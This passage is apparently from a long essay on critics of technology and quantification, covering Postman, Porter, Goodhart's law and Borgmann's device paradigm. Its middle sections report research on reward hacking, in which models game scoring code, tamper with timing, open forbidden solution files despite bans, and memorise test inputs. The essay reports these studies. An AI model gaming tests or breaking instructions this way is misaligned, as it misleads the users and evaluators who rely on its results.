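But his main objection would hold even if the questions were fair and the public well informed. He thinks people work out their opinions by talking, reading and changing their minds, so a pollster who treats an opinion as an object to extract has changed what the word means. In his words, "public opinion is a yes or no answer to an unexamined question". Politicians who follow the polls stop answering for their own decisions.

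Pollsters have found a partial remedy. In 1994 the political scientist James Fishkin brought about 300 people to Manchester for a weekend to question experts and each other about crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to fight crime fell from 57 per cent before the weekend to 38 per cent afterwards. The change supports Postman's view of what an opinion is, but it also shows that polls can measure such changes.

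Postman also says little about how politicians learned what people wanted before polls. They listened to newspaper owners, donors, party bosses and whoever wrote letters. A poll that uses a random sample is as likely to include a cleaner who never writes to her congressman as the owner of the building she cleans.

### Numbers as an answer to distrust

Postman blames the spread of numbers on a culture's faith in technology. The historian Theodore Porter instead thinks officials and professions turn to fixed numerical rules mainly when other people don't trust them. He gives this explanation in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), having set it out at length in his book *Trust in Numbers* (1995).

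His best case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and waterways. From 1936 the law required it to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs. At first its calculations were loose, and congressmen who wanted projects in their districts didn't look at them closely. Then power companies and railways, which regarded the Corps as a competitor, began attacking its figures at hearings. The Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, also both wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control was to decide which of them got it, but the two agencies measured benefits differently and got contradictory results. The fight lasted more than a decade and helped persuade the government to impose uniform methods, so the engineers gave up some of their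 discretion under pressure from powerful opponents.

Accountants had a similar experience. In the 1920s and 1930s some leaders of the American profession argued, much as Postman would have, that figures mislead without an expert's interpretation. But regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. Porter concludes that a profession which may only calculate is a weak one, and that elites are the people who may use their discretion.

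In these cases, numbers mostly protect officials, who can say they were following a rule. But they can also protect people who have to deal with officials. When Cambridge reformers proposed new exams, Musgrave reports, one critic objected to "a hasty secret trial" by examiners with "no knowledge of candidates". That anonymity was the attraction for a clever student without influential friends. Mental tests in American schools reassured parents who suspected that a school was holding their child back, but also gave principals more power over the teachers who knew the children best.

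Postman thinks social scientists adopted statistics to imitate physicists. Porter partly agrees, but points out that psychologists and medical researchers took up statistical tests before physicists did. He argues that researchers in less secure fields had more need to show that they weren't just reporting what they wanted to find. His explanation therefore fits the order of events better. Postman's is more useful for understanding what followed, and Porter agrees that some disciplines narrowed their subjects to suit their methods.

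If Porter is right, getting rid of the numbers would give power back to whoever used to do the judging, rather than simply bring back good judgement. The French social researcher Frédéric Le Play wrote in 1885 that a state with a hereditary aristocracy hardly needs statistics, because its rulers have learned to govern almost by instinct.

### When the formula beats the expert

Postman rejects Taylor's belief that calculation is always superior to human judgement, but for many predictions calculation is at least as good. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts with simple statistical rules, and the experts clearly did better in at most one. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues examined 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and psychology. The rules were clearly more accurate in 63 of them and the experts in 8, while in the rest their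 accuracy was similar.

The rules can be very crude. In 1965 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to tell from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. A rule that added three of the patient's scores and subtracted two others was right 70 per cent of the time. The clinicians averaged 62 per cent, and the best scored 67. Rules can outperform people partly because a rule always produces the same result from the same evidence, while a tired or hurried person may not.

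Postman has no good answer to this when people agree on what they want to predict. A doctor who ignores a more accurate rule out of respect for judgement will make more mistakes, and her patients will suffer. Rules do fail when something unusual happens. Meehl's example was a man who goes to the cinema every week, so a rule predicts that he will go this week, but he has just broken his leg.

Postman's case is stronger when people disagree about the outcome itself. Goldberg counted an answer as correct if it matched the diagnosis psychiatric staff had given the patient, so the rule predicted other people's judgements. Similarly, a formula that predicts university grades can't show whether the grades reflect a good education.

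The numbers here also show that many experts deserve less deference than they get. Postman attacks experts and their numbers together, and he thought each supported the other's authority, but this evidence separates the two.

### Nostalgia and money

Postman knew that people accused him of seeing only the burdens of technology. He replied that it makes life "easier, cleaner, and longer", that most people in the old tool-using Europe were poor and powerless peasants, and that few of their descendants would have gone back. Given this reply, it is unfair to accuse him of wanting to return to that world.

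Postman is more nostalgic about the eighteenth century, when he thinks information, reason and usefulness still belonged together. He lists John Adams among the American founders who assumed that citizens could manage whatever information reached them. But as president in 1798 Adams signed the Sedition Act, under which several newspaper editors went to prison for criticising the government. Most women and nearly all slaves had no part in the public debate that Postman admires.

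The objection that Postman neglects capitalism is harder to answer. He does name "the genius and audacity of American capitalists" as a cause of technopoly, and he says that new technologies create winners and losers. But he then describes a culture "conspiring against itself" and rarely asks who is paying for the numbers. He says television ratings put programmes under the "iron rule of public opinion". Yet in 1971 the American network CBS cancelled a group of rural comedies and variety shows, some of them still among the twenty most-watched programmes in the country. Ratings alone would have kept the shows on the air, but CBS earned its money by selling particular audiences to advertisers, and these viewers were too old and too rural for them.

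### A curriculum against technopoly

Postman wanted individuals to become "loving resistance fighters", who stay loyal to the best American traditions and ignore a poll unless they know what questions were asked and why. For society, he proposed a new curriculum organised around the story of humanity's attempts to overcome ignorance and disorder. Teachers would present every subject as history, so a pupil studying the atom would also learn about Democritus. Every school would teach the philosophy of science, semantics (how words get their meanings), the history of technology and comparative religion, and would favour Mozart and Shakespeare over whatever was popular. He did not expect this to stop technopoly, but hoped it would start a serious conversation.

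Much of this would make a good education even if Postman is wrong about technology. But he doesn't say how teachers should mark it, which is a strange omission after his discussion of Farish. If a school gave percentage marks to papers on the dangers of quantification, its pupils might learn a different lesson from the one he intended.

He also leaves out statistics, the subject that would best help pupils with the problems in his own examples. A pupil who understands measurement error knows why a score of 71 doesn't reliably indicate a true value above 70. In 1986 the psychologists Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Richard Nisbett reported that people reasoned better about everyday problems after even brief training in the idea that small samples can mislead.

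## Did they anticipate the dangers of optimising a measure?

A measure can go wrong because people have started to aim at it, a problem that economists and AI researchers call Goodhart's law. Ellul, Illich and Postman all described similar problems, though each was somewhat different.

### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England, stated the law in a 1975 paper for a conference in Australia. He wrote that a pattern seen in past data tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He was writing about the money supply. British officials had seen a fairly steady relationship between interest rates and the amount of money in the economy, and they hoped to control the amount of money by changing interest rates. The relationship broke down soon after they began to rely on it. Lopopolo (2026), in the Quartz article *A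 50-year-old economics law*, says Goodhart was talking about inflation targets, but central banks only began to adopt those around 1990.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about public policy in 1976. He argued that the more a number counts in decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was the share of crimes the police solve, which detectives could raise by offering leniency to burglars who confessed to extra burglaries. Manheim and Garrabrant write in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that Campbell arguably deserves the credit for the idea.

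The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", comes from a 1997 article on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace this modern version of the law to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin, a historian of examinations. Hoskin also wrote the 1979 article from which Postman took the story of William Farish and the first exam marks. Goodhart and Campbell could not have drawn on *Technopoly*, which appeared more than fifteen years after their papers.

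### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the first with a basketball team that picks players by height, and the same team could run into all four:

- Regressional: height is only loosely related to skill, so the tallest applicant is probably not the best player.
- Extremal: the relationship holds for ordinary heights and fails beyond them. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
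- Causal: the coach raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect skill, for example by giving the whole team thick-soled shoes.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims manipulates the measure, as when an applicant hides lifts in his shoes to get a place.

The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on who relies on the measure. A teacher who changes her pupils' marks makes them useless for planning her own lessons, but if the school uses the marks to judge her, she is deceiving the school.

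### How much of a high score is luck?

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose that a score *U* is the sum of the true value *V* and an independent error *X*, and that both are normally distributed with a mean of zero, so that zero means average. Someone who sees a score of *u* should then expect a true value of

*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*X*))

Variance measures how spread out a quantity is, so the fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences. If the true value *V* and the error *X* have equal variances, the fraction is one half. A score of 4 then predicts a true value of 2, and the other 2 points are, on average, error. If the error has three times the variance of the true value, a score of 4 predicts a true value of only 1.

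Gao and colleagues point out that on this model a higher score always predicts a higher true value. Someone who picks the top scorer will usually be disappointed but still do better than someone who picks at random. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four problems to beat, because people can discount the scores in advance. The discount matters most when some scores are noisier than others. If the true value has a variance of 1, a candidate with a score of 5 and an error variance of 3 has an expected value of 1.25. A candidate with a score of 4 and an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 2 and is the better choice.

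The result is different if the error has a heavy tail, which means that enormous errors, though rare, are much more common than under a normal distribution. In an invented example, two tests measure the same normally distributed ability, which has a variance of 1. The first test has normal error, also with a variance of 1. The second is exactly right 999 times in 1,000, but the other time a glitch adds 10 points. The table gives the average true ability of the people who score above each cutoff.

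| Cutoff | Test with normal error | Test with a rare glitch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The second test is better for ordinary purposes but useless for finding the very best people. Only about one person in 3.5 million has a true ability above 5, while one in 1,000 benefits from a glitch, so nearly everyone who passes the highest cutoff does so because of a glitch. Someone who checked the test on a few hundred ordinary people would probably conclude it was excellent.

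A cutoff well above 10 would make the second test useful again, because even a glitch would no longer be enough to reach it. Raising the cutoff doesn't solve the problem when the error has a true heavy tail, since a still larger error is always possible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the people above the cutoff approaches the overall average as the cutoff rises. If the error has a light enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, their average keeps rising.

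In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the law weak when excessive optimisation is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. The heavy-tailed case that Kwa and colleagues describe is weak in this sense, because the people above a very high cutoff are no better or worse than average. Harm requires a further effect, as when a pupil stops studying because she has learned to cheat.

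### When optimisation makes AI worse

Companies commonly train language models on a measure of this kind. People compare pairs of answers, a "reward model" learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues studied what happens to the real quality of the answers as the scores go up. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers it had ranked, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and used the large one to score the resulting answers.

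The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and the system kept the highest-scoring one, the true reward *R* followed the formula

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would normally write, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and is back to zero at *d* = *α*/*β*, so going twice as far as the best point wipes out the whole gain. Gao and colleagues found the formula by choosing among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

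Normally distributed noise can't cause such a fall, so they attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, the reward model will score length highly, and the language model will keep adding words after they have stopped helping. Heavy tails are another possible cause, but Kwa and colleagues tested two public reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. They warn that future ones may be different.

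More human comparisons help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) found that with *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on how far the model may move (*K* is *d* squared), the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log *M* or of *K*, whichever is smaller. Raising *K* much above log *M* therefore gains nothing and risks making the answers worse. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, which means going from 1,000 comparisons to a trillion. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, but they used at most 300,000 comparisons, so this is a long extrapolation. Like Gao and colleagues' study, the paper used a large model instead of people, and neither covers cases where people prefer an answer that is bad for them.

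### Passing the test without doing the task

AI researchers call behaviour "reward hacking" when it scores well without doing what the developer or user wanted. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an innocent case. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained later models on some of the results, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins.

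In other cases the model seems able to tell the score from the goal. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes a test in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a fast program. Instead, o3 wrote code that found the answer the scoring system had already worked out and interfered with the timing. When METR asked whether this plan fitted the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. Such behaviour occurred in only 0.7 per cent of runs on METR's broadest set of tasks, but in every o3 run on one harder task.

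In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by breaking the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set of realistic tasks but only 2.9 per cent of a set of shorter ones. Simple changes sometimes lowered its pass rate sharply. Stricter wording reduced it from 92 to 1 per cent on one set, and letting the model stop and ask for a human reduced it from 54 to 9 per cent on another.

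Newer models still have this problem. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) ran four 2026 models on *ImpossibleBench*, and the models cheated on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. Roth and colleagues also left a folder of solutions and tests where models could find it. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5 per cent of tasks without a warning, in 15.9 per cent after a general warning about unintended shortcuts, and never after an explicit ban. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them more often with the general warning than without it, and still did so in 16.3 per cent of tasks after the ban. The figures without a warning are weak evidence of cheating, because the note in the folder described the files but didn't forbid reading them. In one case without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again.

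In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents visible tests of single features, then used hidden tests to check the features in combination. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did much worse on the hidden ones, especially in large programs. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had just memorised the test inputs. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but an honest programmer's work can also pass simple tests and fail complicated ones. They found smaller gaps in more capable models, while Zhong and colleagues mostly found more cheating in such models, so it isn't clear whether the problem shrinks as AI improves.

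Reward hacking also makes AI harder to measure. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same way. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

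### Amazon's leaderboard

People do the same when they have a reason to. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily to pump up internal usage scores* reports that in 2026 Amazon wanted more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI every week, and ranked employees by how many tokens (the small pieces of text a language model processes) they used. Some employees responded by giving an in-house AI agent unnecessary work, according to the Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Amazon said the figures wouldn't count in performance reviews, but NeuronFeed quotes an employee who told the Financial Times that managers were looking at them anyway and that tracking usage "creates perverse incentives".

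This is the adversarial mechanism, since Amazon presumably wanted its staff to work better while some of them wanted to look enthusiastic. It can do great harm. Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, recalls that the American bank Wells Fargo pressed its employees so hard to sell extra products that they opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent.

Lopopolo describes a different mistake, "surrogation", in which managers stop treating a number as an imperfect sign of success and start treating it as success itself. He thinks this happened at Meta, which also ranked employees by their use of AI. Surrogation is much closer to what worried Postman.

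### When the measure replaces the goal

In Goodhart's law, the goal stays the same while the measure drifts away from it. Amazon's employees fit this description, since they knew the extra tasks were pointless. Postman feared that people would lose the ability to tell the measure from the goal. He begins *Technopoly* with a story from Plato, in which the god Theuth offers writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replies that pupils who rely on writing will have a reputation for wisdom "without the reality". This part of his answer is close to Goodhart's law, because a reputation for wisdom is a useful sign of wisdom until people find an easier way to get the reputation.

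But Postman is more interested in Thamus's warning that people will confuse memory with looking things up. He saw the same kind of change in exam marks, which can become what teachers and pupils mean by "learning". He thinks people rarely notice, because the word stays the same.

The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen gives the most exact account of this change, which he calls value capture. A person begins with values that are rich and subtle, or are becoming so. An institution or a device then presents a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the person comes to base decisions on that instead. One of his examples is the fitness tracker.

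Suppose a woman buys a tracker because she wants to be healthy. If she ties it to her dog to get a discount from her insurer, she is gaming the measure, as Amazon's employees did. If she walks 10,000 steps on a sprained ankle and makes it worse, steps have stopped being a good guide to her health, and she will regret the walk by her own standard. In both cases she still has her original goal. Value capture occurs if she gives up swimming, which she loved and which did her good, because the tracker doesn't record it, and she no longer thinks she has lost anything. She has then replaced her goal of being healthy with the step count.

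A tracker that recorded swimming and injuries would help with the sprained ankle. It would do less about value capture, because she would still let a manufacturer decide what being healthy means for her. Value capture is also harder to notice, since she reaches her new goal and isn't disappointed.

Not every such change is a loss, however. Someone may take up running to improve a number and come to love running. To show that a measure has done harm in this way, a critic has to argue that the earlier value was better, but Postman mostly assumes this.

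The evidence only partly supports Postman. Butler's experiment with schoolchildren suggests that marks can change what pupils care about. But Amazon's employees pursued a number they didn't believe in, and o3 did something similar after training that had probably rewarded high scores. Postman's main remedy was an education that teaches people to question what numbers mean. The employees could already do that, and a manager who stopped counting tokens would have helped them more.

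Value capture may be a greater danger for the people who build and test AI than for the models, which may never have had a richer goal to lose. If developers came to equate capability with high scores, they would stop looking for gaps like the one METR found between 11.3 and 270 hours.

### The pressure and the error

Ellul's concept of automatism explains why institutions keep choosing whatever scores best, but he had no theory of how the scores go wrong. He compared choosing the better method to seeing that 4 is greater than 3, and assumed that both numbers were accurate. With the glitchy test, people who scored above 5 were no better than average, while those who scored above 2 were mostly very good. An institution that automatically took the top scorers would fail by its own standard. Ellul paid little attention to such failures because he thought technique usually achieved what it measured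 and damaged what it left out.

Ellul came closer in *The Technological System*, where he wrote that societies fail to correct some harms because technical data leave out things like the quality of life. Gao and colleagues cite later mathematical work showing that a measure which omits something important can, under certain conditions, lead to unlimited losses. A system that optimises only the measured part will give up any amount of the rest for a slightly higher score. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also based a scenario of declining human control on the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Ellul noticed the omission but didn't explain why stronger optimisation should make its effects worse.

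Illich came closest of the three to describing a curve like the one Gao and colleagues found. His second watershed, described two years before Goodhart's paper, is the point where such a curve starts to fall. But he attributed the downturn to people losing the ability to do things for themselves, which could happen even if every statistic were accurate and nobody tried to manipulate it.

None of these critics could say how much optimisation is too much. Gao and colleagues could, because they defined a large reward model's preferences as the truth and could check every answer against them. People who run a school or a hospital have no such standard. They may know, as Illich did, that results get worse past some point, but they have to judge where that point is from other imperfect measures.

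## What is lost when a device does the work?

Borgmann was more interested in technology that gives people exactly what they wanted than in measures that fail. A central heating system that keeps every room at 20 degrees has met its target, and few of its owners would go back to a wood stove. He thought they had still lost something, and that they overlook the loss because they assume the stove was only for keeping warm.

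### From the hearth to the thermostat

In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of his 1984 book, Borgmann describes heating a house in Montana a century earlier. Someone had to fell trees, saw and split the logs, and haul and stack the wood before a fire could be lit. In his account, the father cut the firewood, the children kept the firebox full and the mother built the fire. The family gathered at the stove to work and rest, and some of the other rooms were unheated.

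Borgmann calls the stove a "thing", an object that people can't separate from its surroundings or from the effort and company that go with using it. The stove provided warmth, but it also gave the house a centre, the children a way to learn skills, and everyone a job that the others relied on. Central heating provides only the warmth. Borgmann calls this kind of object a "device" and distinguishes its *commodity*, which is what the device is for, in this case warmth, from its *machinery*, which is what produces the warmth, such as the boiler, the pipes and the gas supply.

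Engineers can replace the machinery completely while the commodity stays the same. As Borgmann points out, nobody is confused when a quartz watch replaces one with a spring and a balance wheel. The machinery also tends to disappear from view, because users have to attend to any part they notice. Early television sets were bulky boxes with a small, fuzzy picture, while a modern set is little more than a screen.

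Rich people had warmth without chopping wood long before boilers. But a feudal lord had to deal with his servants' moods, frailty and disobedience, so he never enjoyed the warmth entirely apart from the people who produced it. Someone with a thermostat can keep warm without knowing that such people exist.

Borgmann says that a good is *available* when it is "instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe, and easy". Each condition removes one of the burdens that came with the stove. The family had to wait for the fire, stay near it, take care not to burn the house down, and do the work. Someone freed from these burdens can enjoy the warmth without doing or knowing anything else. Borgmann defined availability this way because modern technology promised to free people from toil and enrich their lives, and an available good seems to do both.

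Borgmann argues that even if the owner studied her boiler until it was no longer mysterious, the knowledge would stay in her head. She can't repair a microchip by hand, and understanding a thermostat won't make her better at using it. She also can't learn from the boiler who made it or what their town is like. Borgmann contrasts this with the work of George Sturt, an English wheelwright who published a memoir in 1923. Sturt's shop built carts for particular farms and fitted their dimensions to the local soil, the hills and the customer's horses, "often to the sixteenth of an inch". The picture is attractive, but Borgmann takes Sturt's word for the "kindly feeling" between master and men. Sturt owned the shop, and one of his men might have described the relationship differently.

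### Whose work kept the fire going?

Borgmann admits that people often found the stove's demands a burden, but the family in his example divides the work neatly. In *More Work for Mother* (1983), the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan showed how much of the work in American homes fell to women, who cooked, washed, cleaned and carried as well as tending the fire. Other critics listed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy add that people in earlier centuries kept fires going to survive. Campfires are pleasant today largely because campers don't have to depend on them.

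Cowan's main finding casts doubt on whether household devices saved much work at all. Cast-iron stoves burned less wood than open hearths, so men and boys had less to cut, but women cooked more varied meals on the new stoves. Washing machines made each load far quicker, but families also sent less to laundries, owned more clothes and washed them more often. In 1974 the sociologist Joann Vanek reported that American women without paid jobs spent about 52 hours a week on housework in the 1920s and about 55 in the 1960s. They had gained cleaner clothes and better meals instead of free time. Women have come to do much less housework since then, as more of them took paid jobs and men began to do more.

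Newer devices can also create more work. The philosopher Verbeek (2002), in *Devices of Engagement*, cites 1993 research on microwave ovens. A cook who used to make one meal for everybody could now prepare separate portions, one with extra pepper and another without salt, and so had more to do.

Cowan's history supports Borgmann's claim that devices broke up shared work, since fathers and children lost their jobs at the hearth while mothers carried on alone. But it undermines his claim that a device relieves people of everything except enjoyment, because devices often relieved one member of the household and left another as busy as before. Women who had carried the wood and ashes also had less reason than Borgmann to miss the stove.

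### Music on demand

Borgmann applied the same analysis to recorded music. Before there were recordings, a family that wanted music at home had to make it.

| | Playing music at home | Streaming a recording |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous | Only after somebody has learned the piece | Yes |
| Ubiquitous | Only where there are players and instruments | Almost anywhere |
| Safe | The players may make mistakes | It sounds the same every time |
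| Easy | It takes years of practice | It takes one tap |

When a device supplies music, the music is the commodity, and the machinery that delivers it has changed from gramophones to record players, CD players and phones. A printed score also stores music, but as instructions that somebody has to learn to read and play. A CD gives the music to anyone who presses a button, which involves no skill that improves with practice.

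There is some evidence that recordings displaced playing. American factories made more than 360,000 pianos in 1909 and well under half as many in 1929, although the population had grown by about a third. Radio and gramophones spread during those years, but so did cars and cinemas, which gave families other things to do in the evening.

The Danish psychologist Aagaard (2024), in *Nemt, bekvemt og meningsløst* ("Easy, convenient and meaningless"), admires Borgmann but thinks he was wrong about CDs. When Aagaard was young, CDs were expensive and changing them was a nuisance, so he usually heard an album to the end and often came to love the songs he had not bought it for. To him, the CD was close to being a "thing" in Borgmann's sense, and streaming is the device. He adds that listeners have skills of their own, such as patience, and that concert audiences don't practise an instrument either.

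His example suggests that people judge devices partly by what they grew up with. It also shows that the difference between things and devices is a matter of degree. Borgmann accepted this and described a continuum with clear cases at each end and many "intermediates" between them. A CD, for example, falls between a piano and a playlist in how much it requires of the person using it.

### How liberation turns into consumption

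In *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life*, Borgmann credits technology with conquering hunger and disease. He later called the years from about 1850 to 1950 technology's "constructive" phase, when it gave people clean water, warm houses and protection from epidemics. After that, he thought, engineers and companies went on using the same methods for less and less important purposes, such as selling flavoured water in plastic bottles.

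Borgmann thought the promise of liberation treated every effort as a burden to remove. He distinguished bad burdens, such as cholera, from good ones, such as cooking for friends. People who ignore the difference have no reason to stop removing burdens once the bad ones are gone. In examples Aagaard takes from Borgmann, they come to feel that it is unreasonable to have to open their own garage door or wait twenty minutes for a frozen dinner.

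People spend most of the time that devices save them on things that are easy to start. Aagaard explains this with Borgmann's idea of thresholds. A run has a high threshold because the runner has to change her clothes and go out in the cold, but she is usually glad afterwards. Television has a low threshold and, Borgmann thought, a correspondingly low reward. A tired person in the evening compares the thresholds rather than the rewards. Borgmann called the result "ironical" because people who had gained the freedom to live more fully used it to consume more commodities.

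Borgmann (2002), in *Response to My Readers*, cites research by Robert Kubey and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who gave people pagers and asked them to write down how they felt whenever the pager went off. People felt relaxed while they watched television, but the relaxation ended when they switched it off, and they remained passive and less alert. This fits Borgmann's account, although people who already feel tired or lonely are more likely to watch.

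Borgmann's claims about happiness are weaker. In 1984 he suggested that people became less happy as their standard of living rose, but he later conceded that the evidence did not show this. Achterhuis thinks this concession defeats the whole argument, since Borgmann had criticized technology for not bringing the happiness people were promised. Borgmann replied that technical progress adds less and less happiness as societies get richer, and eventually none. He added that he had also judged societies by their excellence, meaning how far people develop their abilities.

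The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported in 2008 that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and found no income above which satisfaction stops rising. But Americans said they were about as happy in the 2000s as in the 1970s, although they had become much richer. The evidence is consistent with Borgmann's later claim about the United States but doesn't support it as a general law. His argument about excellence depends on readers sharing his view of which abilities matter, not on these surveys.

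### Why a neutral government favours devices

Liberals generally hold that a government shouldn't decide for its citizens what a good life is. Borgmann replied that a society organised around devices has already settled on consumption as the answer.

A government that wants to stay neutral will try to give people things that are useful for any purpose, such as higher incomes, cheap electricity and good roads. Commodities suit this policy because one person can buy them and enjoy them alone. A choir needs a hall, an evening when all its members are free, and neighbours who keep turning up, and people can't buy these with a tax cut. The policy therefore does more for televisions than for choirs, even if every minister prefers choirs. Borgmann thought conservatives were no better, since they praised family and community while supporting economic policies that weakened both.

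A liberal can accept much of this and still want a neutral government. In 1985 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a state may support the arts because this gives people a richer range of choices, without claiming that any one choice is best. The same reasoning would cover halls and sports fields. Borgmann also thought governments should fund and endorse religious celebrations, because religion was the deepest thing most Americans had in common. An atheist would then have to pay for other people's worship, which liberal neutrality is meant to prevent. Borgmann's argument is a good reason for governments to spend money on shared places, but it doesn't show that they should rank ways of life.

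### Running and the culture of the table

Borgmann's alternative to consumption was a life built around "focal" things and practices. *Focus* is Latin for "hearth", and in English it means the point where something becomes clear. A focal thing brings people's attention and abilities together and matters to them for its own sake. A focal practice is the regular commitment that keeps that thing in their lives.

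Running is one of Borgmann's two main examples. A driver presses a pedal and the engine does the work, while a runner's effort and her movement are the same thing. She also feels the hill and the weather that the driver passes through in comfort. Borgmann imagined a jogger who takes a job in a city far from her mountain trail, where her employer offers her a perfect simulator that even reproduces the smell of pines. He thought it would still be a poor substitute, because she could leave at any moment or swap the mountain for a rainforest, so she would never have to commit herself to a real place.

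His other example, the "culture of the table", is more sociable: someone plans and cooks a meal, perhaps from a family recipe, and everybody sits down together and talks. If four members of a family each microwave the same dish at different times, they eat the same food but lose the conversation, the cook's skill and a reason to be home at the same time. The company matters because running on its own would be a thin basis for a good society. According to Achterhuis, a keen runner himself, the Dutch philosopher Pieter Tijmes gave a lecture called "Stop running", which objected that running leaves out other people.

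Borgmann emphasised practices because people rarely act on their good intentions at the end of a working day. If a family decides every evening whether to cook, they will often use the microwave instead. If they decide once to eat together at seven, they no longer have to weigh the effort of cooking each time they are tired. He wrote that a practice shelters what people care about "against the vicissitudes of fate and our frailty".

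### Testimony instead of proof

Borgmann didn't think he could prove that running or a shared dinner is good. He recommended what he called "deictic" discourse, from a Greek word for showing. The speaker describes the thing itself, rather than her own feelings, and invites the listener to look or try. Aagaard compares the speaker to a witness. A runner might tell a friend what the hills look like at six in the morning and offer to take him along. Unlike someone who rejects a proof in geometry, the friend can say no without making a mistake in reasoning.

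Achterhuis doubts that testimony like the runner's can do more than encourage people to try what the speaker happens to like. That is a little too dismissive, because a friend can check the testimony by running with her. But people who tried running and hated it rarely speak publicly about it, so listeners hear a biased sample.

The method also doesn't single out the activities Borgmann preferred. He said that on a focal occasion people don't want to be anywhere else, with anyone else or doing anything else, and that they will remember it well. Aagaard points out that watching an international match on television can pass this test. A devoted player of video games could sincerely say the same. Borgmann objects that people can leave a game or a broadcast whenever they like, without consequences. But to show that this makes these activities worse, he has to assume that the demands of real places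 and people are valuable, which is what his testimony was meant to establish.

### Can devices engage people too?

Verbeek thinks Borgmann uses "engagement" in two senses. When Borgmann describes the stove, engagement mostly means effort. People chopped wood because they needed heat, and most would have taken the heat without the chopping. His account of running uses the word for doing something worthwhile for its own sake. Central heating removes the need to chop wood, but a device can't replace a run in the same way, because people don't go running to get somewhere. Devices therefore threaten focal practices such as running only indirectly, by offering easier ways to spend the time.

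Verbeek also thinks devices can engage people in the second sense. Many students who move often and share a house could not keep playing the piano without an electronic one and headphones. With a CD player, someone can compare several pianists' versions of Bach's *Well-Tempered Clavier* without needing a pianist present.

Andrew Feenberg makes the objection more general. Achterhuis explains that Feenberg analyses technology on two levels. On the first, designers take things out of their context and reduce them to useful functions, much as Borgmann says. On the second, designers and users fit the result back into their lives, often in ways nobody planned. One of Feenberg's examples is a 1990s online discussion group where people with ALS, a fatal disease that causes gradual paralysis, compared treatments and talked about dying. The philosopher Diane Michelfelder makes a similar case for the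 telephone, which women in the American Midwest used to look after one another.

Borgmann agreed with more of this than his critics expected. In his 2002 response he noted that his original book had already set aside a class of engaging technical objects, which he called "instruments". Good running shoes, for example, let people run farther and more fluidly. But he said that such objects "do not procure but mediate engagement", since the skier is engaged with the slope and snow, not the skis. He thought the telephone brought people closer when they lived far apart but separated them when it replaced visits and letters.

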